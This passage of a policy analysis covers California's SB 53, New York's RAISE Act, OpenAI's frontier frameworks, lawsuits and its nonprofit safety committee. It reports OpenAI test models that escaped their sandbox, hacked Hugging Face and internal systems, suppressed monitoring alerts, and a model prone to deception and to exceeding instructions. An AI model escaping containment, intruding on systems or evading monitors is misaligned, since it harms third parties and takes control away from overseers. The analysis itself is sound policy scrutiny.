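The penalties also differed. If a model caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to act.

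Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. He then appointed a working group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote his new bill to follow the report.

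The bill lost several more provisions before it passed. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own protocols. The July text would also have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to disclose why it was going ahead, and it would have had to report what limits it had placed on outside testers. Developers would have had to report any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

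None of these provisions is in the final act. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

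The final act improved on the July text, which required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. It added the words "comply with" and set a penalty for failing to comply. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 became law, after a 37–0 Senate vote at an earlier stage.

The September cuts meet part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, since trade groups opposed the bill and legislators weakened it in response. But the record does not establish that every cut moved the law away from the public interest. A higher revenue threshold spares smaller companies, and no one had shown that enough qualified auditors would exist by 2030. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposing it. Dropping the requirement to disclose reasons is harder to defend, since developers already had those reasons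 and could have redacted trade secrets.

### New York's RAISE Act

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it closely with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

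The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

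The prohibition was the only part of the New York bill that would have let a court judge whether a release was safe enough. Without it, both states' laws test whether the developer did what it said it would do.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

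The dispute is about one table in the framework. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI listed several requirements, including safeguards "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. The safeguards requirement has no condition attached. But a neighbouring column, which describes the danger, refers to models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

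OpenAI read the words in that column as limiting the requirement. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework.

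The framework gives this reading some support. An appendix lists arguments a developer could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model cannot act autonomously. However, the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy to support that argument, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust ones. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a command line, and on its staff's judgement. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which checks a model's behaviour after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

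The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of long, multi-stage cyber operations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

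OpenAI also applied different standards of evidence to the two capabilities. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it waived the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy. If it had applied the more cautious cybersecurity standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

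The Midas Project has the better argument based on the text. A requirement written without a condition should be read as having none, and a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can clarify it before a release. But the case is less clear than the group suggests, because a court would probably read the whole table, including the column about the danger. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not decide the case, because it covers false statements, not a failure to follow the framework. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

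The act required OpenAI to publish a changed framework with a justification only if it was changing its rule, not if it was just clarifying it. A developer that drafts a commitment vaguely can therefore narrow it later without making a formal change. By August 2026, six months later, OpenAI was still preparing the next version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

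The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only the attorney general can sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It had announced no case at that point. The office does not have to explain a decision not to sue, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted OpenAI's reading, judged the matter too minor or never looked into it.

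### Separate documents for the law

The complaint assumed that SB 53 enforced the Preparedness Framework. Developers can keep such a framework outside the law by writing a separate one for compliance. Before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and similar laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it went further than the law required.

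Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did this openly and gave its reasons at length, but if the compliance document alone counts as its framework, SB 53 did not require it to explain the change.

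OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice. Comparing the two frameworks shows which commitments OpenAI exposed to California's penalties.

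The two frameworks differ first in how they treat internal use. The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially extend what AI can do, and it contains the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, internal models "in some cases", which it does not define. It describes its second tier of cyber capability in terms that closely resemble the old High threshold, but it omits the requirement at the centre of the Midas complaint.

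Both documents leave outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. Under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, it "will work with third-parties" where this is available and feasible. Under the new document, it "may solicit and obtain" outside input. The first wording commits OpenAI to act once it has decided that deeper testing is needed, so an attorney general could ask whether it had made that decision and then done nothing.

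The largest difference is that the Frontier Governance Framework omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development, although it describes its third cyber tier in almost the same words as that framework's Critical threshold. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. This implies that development could stop but does not specify when it must. The framework did not clearly forbid the smaller-scale training that OpenAI continued in August 2026.

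In other respects the legal document is more demanding. It uses the statute's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework, though it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It commits the company to publish a change log, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update. The law made OpenAI accept duties it had not chosen, mostly about which risks to consider and what to publish, but the firmest limits on the company's own conduct stayed in the voluntary document.

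This does not prove that OpenAI wrote the second document to escape the first, because a company that must satisfy regulators in California and Europe also has a practical reason to keep its legal duties and its experimental policies in separate documents. The effect on enforcement is the same whatever the motive.

The attorney general still has two ways to bring the voluntary documents under the act. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so a company that misrepresents its voluntary policy can be liable. The act also defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework fits that definition, and the new document refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. A court could conclude that both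 documents are binding, though OpenAI would answer that it had clearly designated only one as its framework under the act.

### The case for the design

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that the legislature did not know, and could not easily have learned, which tests would reveal a dangerous model in 2026. Developers knew more, and they changed their tests several times that year. A statute that fixed a test for cyber capability in 2025 would have been out of date when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. Letting developers write their own frameworks also allowed California to have a law in force within 16 months of the SB 1047 veto, while Congress had none.

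Disclosure is useful in itself, because a developer that must publish its assessments will find it harder to deny later that it knew about a risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom's working group drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer. Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against its published framework. The Midas Project could make a precise complaint only because OpenAI had published both its rule and its account of the release, and the threat of a penalty gave OpenAI a reason to answer the complaint.

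The weakness of this approach is that it gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises to halt development at a defined threshold can be fined for not halting, while one that promises to "take appropriate measures" almost never can. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. On that view, even a small penalty could do some harm, because it discourages precise promises but not vague ones. However, customers and employees may prefer companies with demanding frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their voluntary policies alongside the legal ones.

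Ratification would address the incentive more directly. If an official could reject a framework that lacked clear thresholds, a developer would gain nothing by being vague. But the state would need staff who understand the technology well enough to reject a bad framework, and revisions would take longer. A simpler fix would be to make every published safety commitment enforceable, but companies might then publish fewer of them. SB 53's yearly review will not settle the choice between these options. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the act requires only that they address whether to redefine which models and developers the law covers.

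## The Hugging Face incident: harm before release, with the evidence held by the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described another as more capable and not yet released. OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release the stronger model, so a review of that decision would have come too late to prevent the harm.

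OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the breach to its testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July.

### Why no legal duty applied

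SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. The text in AGORA defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, and exempts access given to an outside firm mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's internal test did not meet this definition, so the company did not have to report on the unreleased model. The act also did not require a fresh review of Sol before the company tested it.

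The duty to report critical safety incidents covers unreleased models, but the break-in is hard to fit into any of the act's four kinds of incident. Nobody had stolen model weights, and OpenAI's loss of control over its models had not caused the death or injury that the act requires. Harm from a catastrophic risk can count without any injury, and the act's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen data might qualify in principle, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

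The remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, is exempt if it happens in a test designed to elicit that deception. KQED overstated this exemption when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which measured how well its models could hack. The attorney general could argue that the exemption did not apply, but would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that their conduct demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI held most of the evidence on both points and also had to decide whether to report.

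There is a good reason to exempt tests, since developers run them to find dangerous behaviour and would have a reason to look less hard if they had to report every such finding. This argument does not cover damage outside the test. Legislators required actual harm for a different reason. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the requirement was among the changes they made in September 2025 to address opposition to the bill.

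A wider definition would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. Both companies went public quickly, and the report would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

The definition matters more for incidents that no outsider notices. According to Xinhua's account of the state's later complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators yearly anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition, that information could omit all the incidents OpenAI acknowledged.

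### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, which the company had not supported until Newsom signed it. Besides a wider reporting duty, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Fortune (2026).

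The company proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This is wider than the present definition in that conduct could count even if it hurt nobody. But it would not cover incidents confined to the developer's own systems, such as the one California later alleged, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

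A duty to monitor would also leave the evidence with the developer. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. A developer could comply by choosing its own monitoring system and keeping the results private, unless the law also gave an outsider access to them.

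Critics were suspicious of OpenAI's request but mostly did not object to what it asked for. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group EncodeAI, found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny" given its behavior at the time. He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading of the company's wider response, that it lets OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting reasonable rules. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had pushed to overturn most state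 AI laws.

OpenAI might well gain from the change, since it was already paying for expensive monitoring and a general duty would impose similar costs on its rivals. That doesn't prove regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires policy to move away from the public interest. The requested change would have brought SB 53 closer to its stated purpose, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called 18 days earlier for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. But California's legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through.

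### What the states could find out

Attorneys general in Iowa and 14 other states had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August to say that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of any earlier intrusions by its models and any staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that courts could penalise the company for failing to do so if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

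The letter's account of the incident came from press reports, OpenAI's public statements and a technical timeline published by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could produce that timeline because the models had attacked its system, which left part of the evidence outside OpenAI's control. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the attorneys general would not have had the timeline.

In the letter, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. The demand is difficult because OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model has reached the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. KQED reports that the company had switched off its models' safety filters during the July test to get accurate results. Without these tests, OpenAI could miss a dangerous capability, and a regulator would have less evidence to review. The attorneys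 general allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI showed that it could run the tests safely, and a rule about test conditions is easier to defend than a ban on testing.

The letter could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, so some states turned to subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced one on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

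SB 53 gave Bonta no routine way to inspect OpenAI before something went wrong. The advocacy group ARI had predicted a year earlier, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the state would therefore have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. California's investigation did follow a public disclosure, which began with the victim.

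### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that long predate frontier AI: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Neither claim directly seeks SB 53's own penalties.

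The unfair competition claim is largely about what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it removed safeguards from the models it was testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That admission is good evidence of poor monitoring but weaker evidence of deception. To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

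A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The known attacks hit particular organisations, so this claim depends heavily on possible future harm. The state says in its complaint that any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, which a judge may find too speculative.

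Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which helps the state show that the danger is continuing. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some were serious. The complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding health information. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also dates access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

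The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single breach. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the unlawful practices.

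The court orders Bonta seeks would matter more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 mentions no such remedy, and a developer that ignored a court order would risk further and heavier sanctions. If Bonta wins, a judge will be able to enforce conditions on pre-release testing.

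The case will also involve a dispute over documents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had "engaged constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. His reply disputes the allegation of obstruction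 only in general terms. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for some redactions, since details of an attack can help other attackers, but a public blog post is a poor substitute for internal records. By suing, the state can demand those records and ask a judge to rule on redactions, so the lawsuit is partly a way to get the evidence.

Pusateri's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that published less would have given the state less to cite. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had revealed no similar incidents, which did not mean that none had happened. If only companies that disclose incidents face lawsuits, the others will learn not to disclose them. A reporting duty for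 all companies would reduce the advantage of not disclosing, though the state would still need a way to detect a company that failed to report.

The lawsuit is also evidence that California has not simply been captured by its AI companies, even though it benefits greatly from them financially. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that venture capital funding, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

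### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. The nonprofits are asking for much more than Bonta. They want an order that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

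The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident and then describes other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It also relies on the companies' own warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Because the plaintiffs can quote executives and published reports, they largely avoid the need to see a company's files. But this strategy also makes the case harder to win, since a warning that future systems could be disastrous does not establish that developing them now is unlawful.

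To make that connection, the plaintiffs argue that the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. They also cite a state law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. SB 53 preserves duties under other laws, so complying with it is not a complete defence. But in SB 53 the legislature chose to let frontier development continue under disclosure rules, so a judge may hesitate to infer a ban from the state's policies.

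The plaintiffs must also show that they have a stake in the case. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from planned work. Bonta does not face this difficulty because he sues on behalf of the people of California.

Even a judge who accepted every argument would struggle to enforce the order, because someone would have to measure whether a new system was more capable than the company's best current one, and the developer runs most of the relevant tests. If "current" included unreleased models, the limit would depend on systems that the court and the plaintiffs had never seen. An order for secure test environments, like the one Bonta wants, is much easier to check.

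Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the judge grants it, OpenAI will face something close to a court-ordered licensing requirement that doesn't apply to its competitors.

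### Models that stay inside the company

All three lawsuits ask judges to control what developers do before release. A rule that applies only at release cannot do this, and it may encourage developers to withhold their strongest models from release. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI is already developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed failures to contain models during testing, according to KQED.

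Keeping a dangerous model from the public protects people from misuse by customers but, as the Hugging Face incident showed, not from the model itself. In August, OpenAI conceded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, eWeek reported.

If a law required a licence for release and a regulator refused one, the developer could still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build a more capable successor, because none of that would require a licence. Companies need revenue from customers, so they cannot withhold every good model, but a model that speeds up research is valuable even if the company doesn't sell it. A developer that expected a refusal might even delay applying and keep using the model in the meantime.

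Lawmakers could apply the rules before release. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies would cover whatever those companies did with their models. OpenAI's August request would have placed duties on developers during training and evaluation. Under these approaches, a developer could not avoid review by not releasing a model. Violations would be harder to detect, however, because internal use involves no release for customers and journalists to see and no licence application that requires the developer to give its evidence to the regulator.

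SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how developers review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but it does not define that phrase, and a single test might not count as extensive use. The state therefore depends on what developers choose to assess and what their employees are willing to report. LawAI notes that the penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the act.

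## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a veto over release inside the company

SB 53 leaves the release decision with the developer, but at OpenAI a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can block a model's release. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would keep this arrangement. They could demand that promise because OpenAI began as a charity.

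### Leverage from charity law

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Shareholders can sue if the directors of an ordinary company neglect its interests. A charity has no shareholders, so state law lets the attorney general act for the people it exists to help. For OpenAI those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta also had authority, because he supervises charities that hold assets in California even if they incorporated elsewhere.

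In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also pursues a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education, with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of lawyers, advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee that campaigned against the change.

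Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Either official could have gone to court and delayed the plan, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a delay. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that nonprofit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in late October, in return for 20 concessions, both officials agreed not to object.

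EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. Blue Cross of California had set the precedent in the 1990s, when it gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Such a transfer would have made the charity more independent of OpenAI, but would probably have given it no say over which models the company releases. Under the final deal, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, and kept its power over safety decisions.

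### The terms that bear on release

Under clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Delaware obtained nearly the same set of commitments. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns, and OpenAI's directors may still do so on other subjects. Not For Private Gain regrets that these subjects include lobbying.

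This rule excludes a bad reason for releasing a model but does not settle when release is right. A director could argue in good faith that a powerful model benefits humanity by speeding up medical research, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a director making these arguments was really thinking about revenue.

Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and must send that contract to the attorney general. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it also oversees models that OpenAI is still training or testing, which SB 53's release reports do not cover.

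Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If the company weakened its Preparedness Framework to let a model through, the committee could therefore still block it. This removes one of the developer's usual advantages, the ability to rewrite the standard before anyone applies it. However, the clause does not require the committee to use this power, so the committee could still approve a model that crosses a threshold.

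The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company (clause 10). The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives any safety information that board receives. If managers do not tell the company's board about a problem, this clause does not entitle the chair to hear about it either. Clause 13 partly makes up for this by obliging the company to give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

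Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. If Bonta proved one, he would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. A company would find such an order harder to treat as a business expense than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. As supervisor of charities, he could also act against the nonprofit's directors if they allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But Bonta and OpenAI are the sole parties to the agreement, so a member of the public who suspected a breach could only report it to him.

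Bonta also needs to find out about a breach before he can act on it. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must tell him in advance about any material change to the safety committee's authority. These are better sources of information than SB 53 gives him, but most of what he learns will still come from OpenAI.

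### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's turn towards profit. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript. He added that its requests for information or more data before a final review had delayed other models too, and that the company had not pushed back.

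Kolter was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that the nonprofit's oversight worked. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee feared. The committee has existed since 2024, so some of the delays may have happened before the memorandum. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

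The delays caused by the committee's questions may be the more important part of his testimony. A committee whose approval is required can hold up a release just by finding the evidence incomplete, much as litigants slowed federal agencies under NEPA. A manager who expects such questions has a reason to run the tests before the committee asks for them, and that effect would not appear in any count of formal requests.

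OpenAI has also held back a model for reasons that don't depend on a veto. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Managers worried by such results can cancel a release themselves. The veto matters when they want to go ahead and the committee does not, and no case is publicly known in which the committee permanently blocked a model.

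Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies to the committee, whose members are directors of a private organisation and do not answer to voters. They answer to the attorneys general, but only for whether they carry out their duties.

The committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face break-in is still unclear. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models. If the members knew, they could have used their authority over development to demand safer tests. If they did not know, their right to approve the company's safety practices was of little use when it was most needed. California's lawsuit over the break-in names the nonprofit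 as well as the company, but Bonta did not base it on the memorandum.

### Independence, staff and scope

Nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. A director with both roles has to look after investors in one and humanity in the other. Under clause 8, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests when they vote on a safety question, so the overlap should not matter in those votes, but people find it difficult to switch loyalties. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the committee to write down its reasons for each important decision at the time it decides. Such records would be easy to keep and would give a court something to examine.

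The memorandum required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. OpenAI met this deadline seven weeks early, on 9 September 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI and who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, he also joined the safety committee and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit outside the company's board.

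The committee's membership matters more, because the committee holds the veto. Fortune (2025) reported that it had four members in November 2025. If nobody has left, Christiano is the fifth, and three of the five still sit on both boards. The memorandum does not require a majority of the committee to be independent of the company.

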